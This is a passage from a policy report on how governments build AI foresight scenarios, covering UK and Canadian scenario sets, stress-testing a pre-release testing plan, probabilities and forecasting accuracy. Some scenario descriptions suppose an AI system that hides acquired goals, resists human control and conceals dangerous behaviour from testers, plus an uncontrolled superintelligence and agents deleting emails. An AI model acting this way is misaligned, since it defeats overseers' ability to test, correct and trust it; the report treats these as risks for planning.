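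The programme's other contracts have regular points for such decisions. ARIA (2025) offered £14.2 million for 27- or 30-month projects on the software and interfaces, with a "go/no-go" decision after 12 months. The cybersecurity teams work in eight-week sprints, and an outside team attacks what they build. According to the current call for proposals, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA reviews new applications every quarter and may make no awards, pause the call or close it early.

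An eight-week sprint may be long enough to test whether verified software survives an attack, but it is too short to judge a new mathematical theory. Researchers are also unlikely to leave secure jobs for a project that could end after one sprint. ARIA has sensibly kept longer contracts for the underlying tools. Ammann has left open whether there will be another call for applications in 2027, which lets ARIA wait for the next models but makes it harder for research groups to keep their teams together.

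## How do governments build and use scenarios of AI's future?

ARIA planned its £18 million award for one pace of AI progress and cancelled it when general models improved faster. A government can use a set of scenarios to test how a plan would fare at several speeds before committing the money. It can also consider futures that differ in other ways, such as who controls the best models.

### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

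The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) uses the method of an earlier set, which the office built in 2023 and published in April 2025. The office worked with more than 70 experts to choose five critical uncertainties about AI in 2030: how capable it would be, who would own and have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how countries would cooperate or compete over it. They described two extreme but plausible outcomes for each, which gives 32 possible combinations.

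Thirty-two scenarios were far too many for a workshop. The team removed those whose parts did not fit together, which left 13. The experts then voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative, so a scenario could be chosen even if no one thought it likely.

The team used morphological analysis to find the combinations that made no sense. This method is for problems that have many interacting factors and can't be reduced to a formula. Analysts list the possible outcomes for each factor and compare them in pairs. If two outcomes cannot occur together, the analysts drop every combination that contains both. Here is a small example with three uncertainties, based loosely on the office's account of how they affect each other.

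| | Narrow adoption | Wide adoption | Few jobs lost | Many jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Fits | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |
| Fast progress | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Narrow adoption | – | – | Fits | Does not fit |
| Wide adoption | – | – | Fits | Fits |

Three uncertainties with two outcomes each give eight combinations. Weak systems cannot replace many people, so slow progress does not fit with heavy job losses, and two combinations go. Firms that barely use AI cannot replace their staff with it either, which removes one more. Five combinations remain:

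- slow progress, narrow adoption, few jobs lost
- slow progress, wide adoption, few jobs lost
- fast progress, narrow adoption, few jobs lost
- fast progress, wide adoption, few jobs lost
- fast progress, wide adoption, many jobs lost

The result depends on judgement. A critic might argue that even fairly weak AI could eliminate many jobs in banking or accountancy. If the analysts agreed, they would restore the combination of slow progress, wide adoption and heavy job losses, bringing the total to six. The grid is useful because critics can point to the cell they think is wrong.

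Comparing pairs of outcomes saves a great deal of work when each uncertainty has many possible outcomes. Six uncertainties with five outcomes each give 15,625 combinations but only 375 pairs. With five uncertainties and two outcomes each, it saves no work, because there are 40 pairs and only 32 combinations. The drawback of comparing pairs is that three outcomes can be compatible two at a time but not all at once. For example, any two of scarce computing power, low prices and very wide use of AI could coexist, but all three could hardly last together.

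### The rewrite of June 2026

The office rewrote the scenarios with the AI Security Institute and DSIT, and published the new set on 15 June 2026. Officials from 13 departments and agencies attended the workshops. Sixteen outside experts, including one from Google DeepMind and one from IBM, reviewed drafts or gave advice.

Labour displacement, previously part of adoption, became a sixth uncertainty. Each uncertainty is scored from 1 to 5, and the team also updated the two extremes. These mark the limits of what is plausible by 2030, so a score of 1 for capability still means AI substantially better than today's. A high score can be undesirable, as with displacement.

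| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These scores come from the scenario narratives. An annex gives Slow Burn 2 for access, where the narrative gives 3.

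In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028, employers keep tight control of AI, and most job losses are in junior roles. Progress also slows in Open Frontier, but open-weight models nearly catch up with closed ones. Many companies and countries then compete at the frontier, and criminals and hostile states use AI to run cyber campaigns lasting weeks.

The Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios both assume AI that matches an average person at most cognitive tasks. In Augmented Growth, people still check most of the AI's work, unemployment is stable, and allied countries agree on safety standards. In Transformation Economy, two American companies supply the leading systems, firms automate whole roles, and only half the people they replace find other work. Comparing the two helps a minister see how much could depend on ownership, adoption and diplomacy, even if the technology were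 the same.

In Take-Off, AI does much of the research needed to improve AI and outperforms experts at almost all cognitive tasks from 2029. The leading system acquired hidden goals in training and resists human control, and its operators dismiss the warning signs because they are in a race.

The revision also corrected an inconsistency in the 2023 scenarios. AI Disrupts the Workforce had widespread job losses but scored only 3 for adoption. Its successor, Transformation Economy, scores 5, because many firms would have to adopt AI before so many people lost their jobs. A consistency check could not easily have caught the inconsistency in 2023, when adoption and displacement were a single uncertainty.

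The scenarios leave out any response by the UK government so that departments can test their own policies against them. This rule is hard to follow strictly. In the Augmented Growth scenario, the Five Eyes intelligence allies have established shared safety standards, and the UK, as a member, presumably helped to establish them. A department that wanted to test a proposal for such standards would first have to remove them from the scenario.

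The Government Office for Science lists several limitations of its scenarios. Shortages of energy, data or computing power could hold AI back in more futures than the scenarios suggest. The scenarios do not treat effects on society, such as loneliness and the quality of jobs, as separate uncertainties. Public trust might turn out to be one of the strongest influences on adoption, particularly if distrust led governments to intervene, but government intervention is outside the scope of the scenarios. Some of the evidence on AI capability comes from METR's measurements, which mostly concern software.

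The most serious limitation is the assumption that more capable AI leads to more adoption. The office accepts that this could be wrong if access were restricted or legal and cultural barriers remained. Yet every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of at least 4, so the set leaves out fast progress with narrow adoption, which remained a possibility in the small grid above. In that future, a government looking for signs of powerful AI in business use and employment might see very little, while a few laboratories had systems that could help someone build a weapon.

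### Stress-testing a plan for safety tests

The office suggests three ways to use the scenarios. Officials can choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there (backcasting). They can add a shock, such as the failure of a policy everyone expected to work. Or they can stress-test a plan by asking how it would perform in each scenario and what they would have to change.

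Suppose the government plans to rely on voluntary agreements under which AI companies let official testers examine new models before release. The plan rests on four assumptions, which fail at different points.

| Assumption | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies can grant early access | Yes | Yes, but there are many more of them | No, the US government shares control |
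| Testers see the version people will use | Mostly | No, users can retrain it | Only after months of use inside the United States |
| Tests reveal dangerous behaviour | Mostly | Partly | No, the system hides it |
| Someone can act on a bad result | Yes | Only before release | Only the Americans, who are in a race |

The plan would still work in Slow Burn, but it would need changes. In this scenario, developers cut their safety research after a market correction in 2028 and concentrate on selling products. The large companies survive and can still open their models to testers, but they have fewer safety staff to help. The typical failures are also more ordinary, such as an agent deleting a firm's emails or following a criminal's instructions. Testers would learn more about these failures from finished products than from a bare model before release.

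In Open Frontier, the plan fails even if officials have spent two years negotiating access, because there are too many models to test and nobody can control an open-weight model after its release. If 20 developers each released two important models a year and the testers could examine eight, they would cover a fifth of the total. Many of the developers would be Chinese and have little reason to sign a British agreement. The testers could examine an open-weight model without permission once it was released, but by then an attacker could have retrained it, and nobody could recall it.

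Take-Off is worse, since the leading American companies have merged into a partnership with their government. Britain, as a close ally, gets limited access several months after the Americans. A company's promise of early access would be useless, because the company would no longer decide who gets it. Even full and early access might not help, because the leading system conceals its aims, its faults look like isolated incidents, and the fixes appear to work. A clean test result could do harm by giving officials a reason to trust the system with more.

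As one example of a shock, the office suggests that checks agreed with the leading laboratories might fail because nobody can evaluate a general system across all its uses. This could happen in any of the three futures, including Slow Burn, where the plan otherwise looks sound.

The fixes also differ by scenario. For Slow Burn, the government could extend the agreements to finished products. For Open Frontier, it should test retrained versions of models, as the Singapore Consensus recommends, and spend more on defences against cyberattacks. For Take-Off, it would need an agreement with the US government, negotiated before any such partnership existed. Skilled government testers who can work without a developer's help would be useful in all three, although in Take-Off the system might deceive them too.

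The Department of Health and Social Care has adapted the scenarios for its own work. It kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, extended them into the future, and tested them in interviews with clinicians, regulators, academics and the AI industry. It dropped the two scenarios with slow progress, reasoning that the question for the health service was how Britain would deploy and govern advanced AI, not whether such AI would exist. Dropping them saved time, but a hospital plan that worked in the three remaining scenarios could still fail if the AI systems it depended on were late or unreliable.

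### The Canadian security workshop

Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, used scenarios for the narrower purpose of exploring what AI could mean for national security. On 26 March 2025 it held a full-day workshop on the subject in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

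*AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota) describes how CIGI built its scenarios from three variables. AI capabilities could follow five paths by 2030, from a stall to exponential growth. People could be able or unable to control the systems reliably. The frontier could have many developers, two, or only one. This makes 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations, from which the organisers chose five.

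| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main danger | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Little better than in 2026, but easier to control | Misuse by attackers | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious Precipice | Close to human level, perhaps one breakthrough away | Economic disruption, and people gradually losing influence over decisions | Manage the disruption and coordinate regulation |
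| Hypercompetition | Two or more superintelligent systems under human control | War between those who control them | Cooperate to reduce the risk of conflict |
| Hyperpower | One superintelligent system under human control | Global tyranny | Cooperate so that it serves everyone |
| Rogue ASI | Superintelligence that nobody controls | Human extinction | Cooperate to prevent its development |

ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI that is far better than people at most or all cognitive tasks. Three of the five scenarios include it, while the British set has one scenario in which AI surpasses experts in all areas. The Canadian organisers favoured extreme futures because officials tend to neglect them. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call a near-total stall "highly unrealistic", and think much the same of reliable human control over superintelligence by 2030. They still included the stall to mark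 the lower limit of what could happen, and controllable superintelligence because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it.

Even in AI Stall, the mildest scenario, the group thought that adoption alone would transform national security, and that security services might miss the change through inertia. In Precarious Precipice, participants feared that people would forget how to do important work by hand once machines did it. The group on Hyperpower named nuclear war as the first and main risk, since a rival might strike before the owner's lead became too large. It added that a rival might act merely because it believed someone had built a superintelligence.

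The main recommendation is that governments prepare now for every scenario, including superintelligence within five years. The organisers wrote the scenarios before the workshop and asked participants to analyse them as if they had come true, so the workshop is not independent evidence that superintelligence might arrive that soon. Because participants did not devise the scenarios themselves, the exercise was also fairly narrow and limited in depth.

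Cass-Beggs and da Mota divide their policy suggestions into "no regrets" measures, which would help in most or all scenarios, and "necessary bets", which address the worst outcomes of a particular scenario. The no-regrets measures include monitoring AI incidents, protecting whistleblowers and securing computer systems against attack. The necessary bets include the ability to stop the creation of superintelligence anywhere in the world and emergency plans for shutting down an uncontrolled system.

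Cass-Beggs and da Mota want governments to start on both the no-regrets measures and the bets, whereas the usual advice would be to carry out the former and keep the latter ready in case they are needed. They argue that AI could advance suddenly and that the cost of acting now is "relatively modest", though they give no figures for it. Some of the bets conflict, so a government can prepare for them all but cannot fully carry them all out at once. For AI Stall, they recommend faster adoption and fewer regulatory obstacles, while for Precarious Precipice they recommend international limits on how much of society AI may automate, if these prove necessary.

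### Discussing a future and playing through a crisis

Participants in the Ottawa workshop received a finished account of 2030 and discussed what it would mean for Canada. In a crisis game, by contrast, players take roles, receive incomplete information and make decisions under a time limit. A control team then works out the consequences and gives the players a new situation that depends partly on their decisions.

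Governments could easily turn Hypercompetition into a game. One team might play the Canadian government, and others the United States, China and an AI company. At the start, the company learns that its newest system can improve itself, and has 20 minutes to decide whom to tell. The Canadian team then hears a rumour without technical details from an ally, while its own officials report unusual activity on the electricity network. The team has half an hour to decide whether to disconnect some systems, ask Washington for information or warn the public.

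The same people could read the scenario at leisure and agree that Canada should contact its allies early. In the game, they might discover that nobody knows which minister can order a disconnection, or that the only official who could interpret the rumour lacks the security clearance to see it. A scenario set therefore suits a question about policy, such as whether to rely on voluntary testing, while a game suits a question about procedures and authority and gives people some practice.

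A single game follows only one path. If the team playing China retaliates, the cause may be one player's personality or a ruling by the control team, so the move is weak evidence of what China would do. Organisers can learn more by running the same opening several times with different players and looking for mistakes that recur.

### Should scenarios have probabilities?

The Government Office for Science does not estimate how likely its scenarios are, because it argues that more data or calculation cannot resolve the uncertainty about AI's future. There is also a practical reason to leave out probabilities. If officials read that Augmented Growth had a 40 per cent chance and Take-Off 5 per cent, most would plan for Augmented Growth and forget about Take-Off. Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2026) likewise presents its four scenarios as tools, not predictions.

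A percentage for a whole scenario would mean little in any case. Each British scenario combines outcomes for six uncertainties. Even if each outcome had a 50 per cent chance given the ones before it, the full combination would have a 1 in 64 chance, or about 1.6 per cent. The scenarios also overlap, since the future may mix parts of several or move from one to another, so their probabilities need not add up to 100 per cent.

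But anyone dividing a budget has to give some futures more weight than others. Suppose a ministry can pay for either more testing before release or better cyber defences, and has scored the benefits out of ten (the scores are invented for this example).

| | A future like Slow Burn | A future like Open Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| More testing | 8 | 2 |
| Better defences | 4 | 7 |

If these were the only two possibilities and p were the probability of the one like Slow Burn, testing would be the better choice when

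8p + 2(1 − p) > 4p + 7(1 − p)

which means when p is above 5/9, or about 56 per cent. The scenarios supply the scores but not p, so on their own they cannot settle the choice. The ministry does not need a precise figure, though. If its advisers put p anywhere between 10 and 40 per cent, it should choose defences.

People can still assign probabilities to scenarios that are published without them. The office suggests that officials might give priority to actions that help in more than one scenario. This is sensible, but anyone who simply counts scenarios gives each the same weight. Equal weights imply a 40 per cent chance of slow progress in the British set and a 60 per cent chance of superintelligence by 2030 in the Canadian set, which neither team intended.

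Views about likelihood also enter scenario work in other ways. One of the office's key findings is that the frontier AI market "is expected to remain highly concentrated toward 2030", which implies that Open Frontier is less likely than the alternatives. The health department's decision to drop the slow scenarios was partly a judgement about probability, though the department gave no number. Readers also add views about likelihood to other people's scenarios. According to the Network for Strategic Analysis' *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider*, the Ottawa exercise concluded that governments must prepare now for human-level or superhuman systems within five years, whereas Cass-Beggs and da Mota had written of preparing for "the possibility" of such systems.

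Cass-Beggs and da Mota try to avoid the problem by arguing that even a 5 per cent chance of human-level AI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible not to prepare. This is a good reason to start preparing, especially with cheap measures such as emergency plans. It helps much less in deciding how much to spend, because a finance ministry could say the same about a pandemic or a war. Governments also cannot use it to choose between conflicting policies, such as promoting AI adoption and limiting it.

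It is better to assign probabilities to the specific events a plan depends on than to the scenarios themselves. For the testing plan, a ministry might ask forecasters how likely it is that an open-weight model will match the best closed one by the end of 2028, or that the US government will control the release of frontier models by 2029. It should ask only after officials have worked through all the scenarios, so that a low estimate does not end the discussion early. Forecasters can revise their estimates every few months while the scenarios stay the same. A government's trust in these forecasts should depend on the forecasters' track record.

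## Do the existing typologies describe these exercises well?

Porter demonstrated his typology on a spy-satellite agency's scenarios and a study of supersonic airliners. Exercises on frontier AI are a harder test of it, because organisers repeat them and the subject changes between rounds. The table classifies four such exercises: the 2026 Singapore Consensus, the research agenda of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the British scenarios for 2030, and the US call for comments on a new national AI research plan. It uses four of Porter's dimensions and adds depth of participation, which he does not separate from breadth. Question marks show entries that are open to dispute.

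| | Singapore Consensus | AISI agenda | British scenarios | US call for comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Informational (?) | Action-oriented (?) | Informational | Action-oriented |
| Time horizon | Not stated | Not stated | Mid-range (?) | Mid-range |
| Participation | Intermediate | Narrow, closed | Intermediate | Intermediate (?) |
| Duration | Months (?) | Years (?) | Months (?) | Months |
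| Depth | Fairly deep | Deep, for a few people | Moderate (?) | Shallow |

The Singapore Consensus fits "informational" better than "action-oriented". Its organisers want to increase investment in safety research, but Casper and Mindermann call it "not a policy document", and it doesn't compare the options for any particular decision. UK AISI's agenda is harder to classify. AISI published it partly to attract collaborators and funding to the field, which an outsider could reasonably call informational. But the agenda also sets out AISI's decisions about what its own staff will work on and whom it wants to hire, so "action-oriented" fits better on balance.

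The US plan was to cover three to five years, which is within Porter's mid-range band of 3 to 10 years. The British scenarios describe 2030 and belong in that band too, but each also has an outlook to 2040, which is 14 years away and falls in the gap between the mid-range and long bands. The Consensus and AISI's agenda have no overall horizon, and assigning them one would be arbitrary. For example, the Consensus warns of cyber disruption within months but gives no dates for the research that might prevent it.

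Porter's broadest value for participation is a "diverse mix, representative process". Anyone could answer the US call, but nobody checked whether the replies represented the population or even the field, so the nearest remaining value is "intermediate". An open call, an invited conference and a set of government workshops therefore all get the same entry.

The duration entries depend on when each exercise began. AISI had been developing its research programme for about 18 months when it published the agenda, so its entry is "years". The Singapore report came out about two months after the meeting. The British rewrite probably took months, although the team reused its method from 2023.

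Depth also changed between the two British rounds. Experts had more say in 2023, when they voted on the final scenarios, than in 2026, when they mainly gave advice or commented on drafts. "Moderate" is a fair description of the depth of the 2026 scenarios.

### What the classification explains

Depth explains the differences between the documents these exercises produced better than breadth does. NITRD, which ran the US call, received hundreds of separate responses because respondents did not have to take account of one another. The Singapore participants all worked on the same draft and produced one text. AISI limited control to a few people, so it could publish a coherent agenda and leave out whatever it thought too sensitive. An open call can lead to a single text only if somebody merges the responses afterwards, and that person then has most of the influence.

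Merging usually involves discarding a lot. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) started with 13,698 public comments sent to US federal agencies. It excluded 10,452 as too short to contain much evidence, and about 80 per cent of these came from individuals. Removing identical and near-identical comments from mass campaigns then left 2,664, or about 19 per cent of the total. This filtering was reasonable for a study of evidence, but an official who applied the same length limit would discard at least 70 per cent of the comments from individuals, and the call would be much less broad than it looked.

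Open calls also differ in ways that Porter's participation scale does not capture. *Lost in Translation* describes how Colombia's government published its final AI roadmap six days after its consultation closed. The government claimed that citizens' feedback had "improved" the roadmap, but the text kept the draft's structure and content. Australia's government matched public concerns to specific measures, set up a temporary expert group to design safeguards, and responded to individual submissions, including an anonymous one. Neither government shared the decision with the public, so both consultations were fairly shallow, but Australian respondents had much better reason to think that someone had read their comments.

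The purpose entries help decide how to judge an exercise. The British scenarios are informational, so it makes more sense to judge them by whether officials understood something better, such as which assumption in their plan was weakest, than by whether a minister changed a policy. The Government Office for Science reports that departments have used the scenarios widely and that they are in regular demand. This shows that the scenarios reached people, but it doesn't show what those people learned.

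The US call, by contrast, was meant to help rewrite a plan, so it is fair to ask whether a new plan appeared and whether it drew on the comments. But organisers need to declare an exercise's purpose beforehand. Otherwise they could excuse any exercise that changed nothing by calling it informational afterwards.

### Foresight methods in national AI strategies

Four hand-picked exercises cannot show what governments usually do. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) counts the foresight methods in a larger group of national AI strategies.

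| Method | Share of strategies | Number, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panels | 80% | 16 |
| Horizon scanning | 65% | 13 |
| Scenarios | 55% | 11 |
| Roadmapping | 45% | 9 |
| Trend extrapolation | 40% | 8 |
| Participatory workshops | 35% | 7 |
| Delphi surveys | 25% | 5 |
| Cross-impact analysis (how one development would affect the chances of others) | 20% | 4 |

The numbers in the last column assume a sample of 20. Azin and Zandhessami give their sample size as "15-20" strategies, but they list 20, and all the percentages above are multiples of five, as they would be for a sample of 20. They chose the countries to cover different regions, levels of wealth and styles of government, so the sample is not random. Half of the strategies are European.

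The sample is also older than it seems. Azin and Zandhessami say it covers 2017 to 2025 and that they took the latest version of each strategy in January 2025, but the newest strategy on their list is Britain's, from September 2021. The percentages therefore describe how governments planned for AI before ChatGPT and would be a poor guide to what they do now.

Two researchers independently coded each strategy, action plan and budget. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.78, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is respectable, but it doesn't show that the documents accurately describe what happened. The coders also counted methods that a strategy used without naming them, so a few paragraphs contrasting two futures for the job market might count as scenarios even if nobody had built a scenario set. Workshops that a government held but left out of its strategy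 could go uncounted. Azin and Zandhessami acknowledge that official documents may not reflect what governments do in practice.

They also class both roadmapping and workshops as participatory methods, although a few officials can write a roadmap on their own. Anyone who added the two categories together would overestimate public involvement.

The coders also scored how explicitly each strategy connected its foresight methods to its policy measures. Roadmapping had strong links to funding, while participatory methods had weak links to regulation. The weak links may mean that governments invite people to discuss AI and then write the rules without them. Because the score is based on wording, they could also mean that a strategy covered workshops and rules in separate chapters.

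The general ranking, with expert panels well ahead of workshops, is believable. It matches the reviews of participation, in which professionals far outnumbered members of the public. But a count of methods reveals even less about an exercise than Porter's typology does, because scenarios count the same whether 70 experts developed them over months or one official wrote them in a weekend.

### What the typologies miss

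The table classifies AISI's agenda as "narrow, closed", but a panel of six professors who had read only published papers would get the same entry. AISI tests models before their release and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's defence laboratory and the national security community. This access to restricted evidence is probably the main reason its agenda deserves attention, and the table does not record it.

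Open calls can exclude such evidence by design. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) invited any interested party to reply, but required every reply to state that it contained no confidential or business-proprietary information. A company that had found a dangerous skill in an unreleased model could have mentioned the skill in its reply only if it was willing to make it public.

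Depth does not measure contributors' access to restricted evidence either. Some of the Singapore contributors work at AISI or at frontier companies and have presumably seen restricted test results. They could shape the text without being free to share all the evidence behind their views.

Classifying exercises by time horizon also has a weakness, because the results may become outdated long before the date an exercise looks ahead to. The first British scenarios described 2030, but the office replaced them 14 months after publishing them, about four years before that date. Both sets count as mid-range by horizon.

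The office tried to make the new set last by concentrating on outcomes by 2030, such as which cognitive tasks people would still do better than AI, rather than on individual models. The earlier round suggests that some parts of a scenario set age much faster than others. When the team reviewed the uncertainties from 2023, they needed only small changes, but the team rewrote all the evidence and narratives. A department could still have organised a workshop around the old uncertainties in 2026, but it would have been unwise to rely on the old evidence about what AI could do.

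Azin and Zandhessami use "anticipatory decay" to mean that foresight results lose influence over decisions over time. They describe it as a common problem, and suggest that the results of some methods stay influential longer than those of others. The idea is useful, but they studied each country's documents at one point in time, so their data cannot show how quickly the results lose influence. They concede that this approach gives limited insight into change.

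Duration is hard to classify when an exercise is repeated. All three of Porter's values (days, months and years) could describe the Singapore Consensus. The 2026 meeting lasted two days, the report took about two more months, and the organisers have been working on successive versions since 2025. A research funder would want to know how long one round takes and when the next is due. In *Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI)*, a web page about the first meeting, the organisers call the Consensus "a living document" and say they still welcome views, but 14 months passed between the two editions.

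The typologies also have no place to record what would cause a revision. UK AISI writes that its list of risks may change as it gathers evidence of their severity and prevalence, but does not say how severe or prevalent a risk would have to become. The Singapore editors updated their text in response to the past year's developments, but chose which developments mattered only after they had happened. Azin and Zandhessami found that the four strategies they rated most coherent, those of Finland, Canada, Britain and Germany, include regular reviews, typically every 12 to 24 months. A fixed date prevents a government from forgetting to review its strategy, but the review may come a year too late or before anything important has changed.

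### Three additional dimensions

Porter wrote that his typology "could certainly be expanded or modified". The additions in the next table are this report's own proposal, and nobody has tested them. The last column reclassifies AISI's agenda.

| New dimension | Possible values | AISI agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Revision interval | Under a year; a year or more; none set | None set |
| Access to restricted evidence | Nobody; some contributors; the people who write the conclusions | The people who write the conclusions |
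| Named triggers | None; at least one | None published |

Duration would then mean the length of a single round, so the entry for the Singapore Consensus would be "months". Porter's other dimensions could stay as they are. His horizon bands would still have a gap, but a planner can write down the year to avoid this.

The original entries made AISI's agenda look like the work of a closed group with no time horizon. The new ones give a better idea of when to rely on it. AISI has evidence that most outsiders lack, so its priorities deserve to be taken seriously. But the agenda gives no date or event that would make AISI reconsider them, so a university using it to plan hiring cannot easily tell when it is outdated. AISI may have such rules internally, since it withholds some of its methods and objectives for security reasons.

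AISI could publish some triggers without revealing anything sensitive. In 2025, for example, it could have said it would review its cyber priorities as soon as a model completed a whole attack on a simulated company network. Models did so within about a year, so everyone would have known a review was due.

The additions would multiply Porter's 10,368 combinations by 3 × 3 × 2, to 186,624, but planners could still follow his advice one dimension at a time. A more serious problem is that organisers could fill in the new entries carelessly, for example by naming a trigger so vague that nobody could tell whether it had occurred. A trigger should count only if two people with the same evidence would agree on whether it had happened.

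Porter himself suggested that when a field changes quickly and unpredictably, a country may do better with many independent efforts and good intelligence about new developments than with careful foresight. He was thinking mainly of opportunities, though, and a country that misses one can often buy the technology later. Waiting is riskier with a technology that can cause serious harm, because there may be no clear sign of danger before the harm occurs.

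## How can foresight keep up when the technology changes within months?

The Government Office for Science published its first set of AI scenarios in April 2025 and a rewritten set in June 2026, 14 months later. The cost of that gap depends on how fast AI was changing. If a measure of AI doubles every d months, then over t months it grows by a factor of

2^(t/d)

Many analysts measure AI progress by the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete. That length grew 4-fold between the two sets of scenarios if it doubled every seven months, and about 11-fold if it doubled every four months.

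Both rates have some support. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), cites a doubling time of roughly seven months since 2019. More recent estimates are shorter. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives 4 to 4.5 months, and AISI has reported a similar figure. In a January 2026 table, METR, which devised the measure, calculated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. At that rate, growth over 14 months would be about 28-fold, although METR has since lowered some recent values by up to 20 per cent.

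The delay was longer than the publication dates show. The office built the first scenarios in 2023, so they were at least 15 months old before outsiders could read them. Even at the slower rate, the length of tasks that AI could complete had more than quadrupled by then.

| Time between editions | Growth if the length doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold |
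| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 12 months | 3.3-fold | 8-fold |
| 14 months | 4-fold | 11-fold |
| 24 months | 11-fold | 64-fold |

The governments whose AI strategies Azin and Zandhessami rated most coherent typically review them every 12 to 24 months, which puts these governments in the lower rows of the table. At the faster rate, task length doubles every four months, so an office that wanted no more than one doubling between editions would have to publish that often.

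### What METR measures

METR starts with a set of software tasks and records how long skilled people take to do each one. It then has an AI model attempt the same tasks. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and b describes how sharply the model's success falls as tasks get longer. METR calls h the model's time horizon, the task length at which its chance of success is 50 per cent. A model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a b of 1 would complete 80 per cent of the tasks that take people 15 minutes, and 20 per cent of those that take four hours. The horizon describes task difficulty in human time, so a 60-minute horizon doesn't mean that the model itself works for an hour.

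This measure is narrow. Most of the tasks involve software, and a computer can usually check the answers, which is rarely true of a diplomat's or a nurse's work. A 50 per cent success rate is also far too low for many jobs. In the example above, an employer who needed 80 per cent would be limited to 15-minute tasks.

AI tools that do better on tests may not make people more productive, either. Sarma and colleagues describe a METR trial in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they used AI tools from early 2025, although they believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. Those tools are now old, but the trial is a good reason not to treat an 11-fold increase in the time horizon as an 11-fold increase in usefulness or danger.

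The measure is also least reliable for the most capable models. In December 2025 METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours. By May 2026 METR's highest estimate for any model was "at least 16 hours", and it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

### How forecasts have fared

If measurements arrive late, a government might turn to forecasts. AI forecasts have a mixed record, and have both overestimated and underestimated progress.

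In 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament, some of them experts in their fields and others "superforecasters", who have unusually good records of prediction. Thirty-eight of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6 per cent. Across four AI questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7 per cent, compared with 24.6 per cent for experts.

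The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected machines to remove between 0.3 and 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the machines removed 0.01 million. A government therefore could not have corrected their forecasts by assuming faster progress in every technology.

Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple rule that the current trend would continue. The group's median was much more accurate than its typical member, but it did not clearly beat that rule. Trend lines have worked for AI before. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) cites a 1995 textbook that extrapolated from chess programs' ratings since 1965 and correctly predicted that one would overtake the world champion in 1997.

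Forecasts for a single year have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025.

| Subject of the forecast | Median forecast | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
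| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
| Cybench, security competition tasks | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% | Too fast |

Most of the survey's respondents followed AI closely, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They still underestimated the companies' revenue by almost half. For a government, their most serious error was probably giving only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high that year, which it did.

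A forecast can also miss because the test is faulty. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them had checks that rejected correct answers. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a model that solved all the others would score roughly 84 per cent. The forecast of 88 per cent may have been too high mainly because nobody had noticed how many checks were broken.

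Experts on a standing panel have also underestimated the pace of progress. In late 2025 the panel's median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The model had come out on 11 December, while the survey was still open. But the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five and earlier models had solved three between them, so the percentages make the jump look larger than it was.

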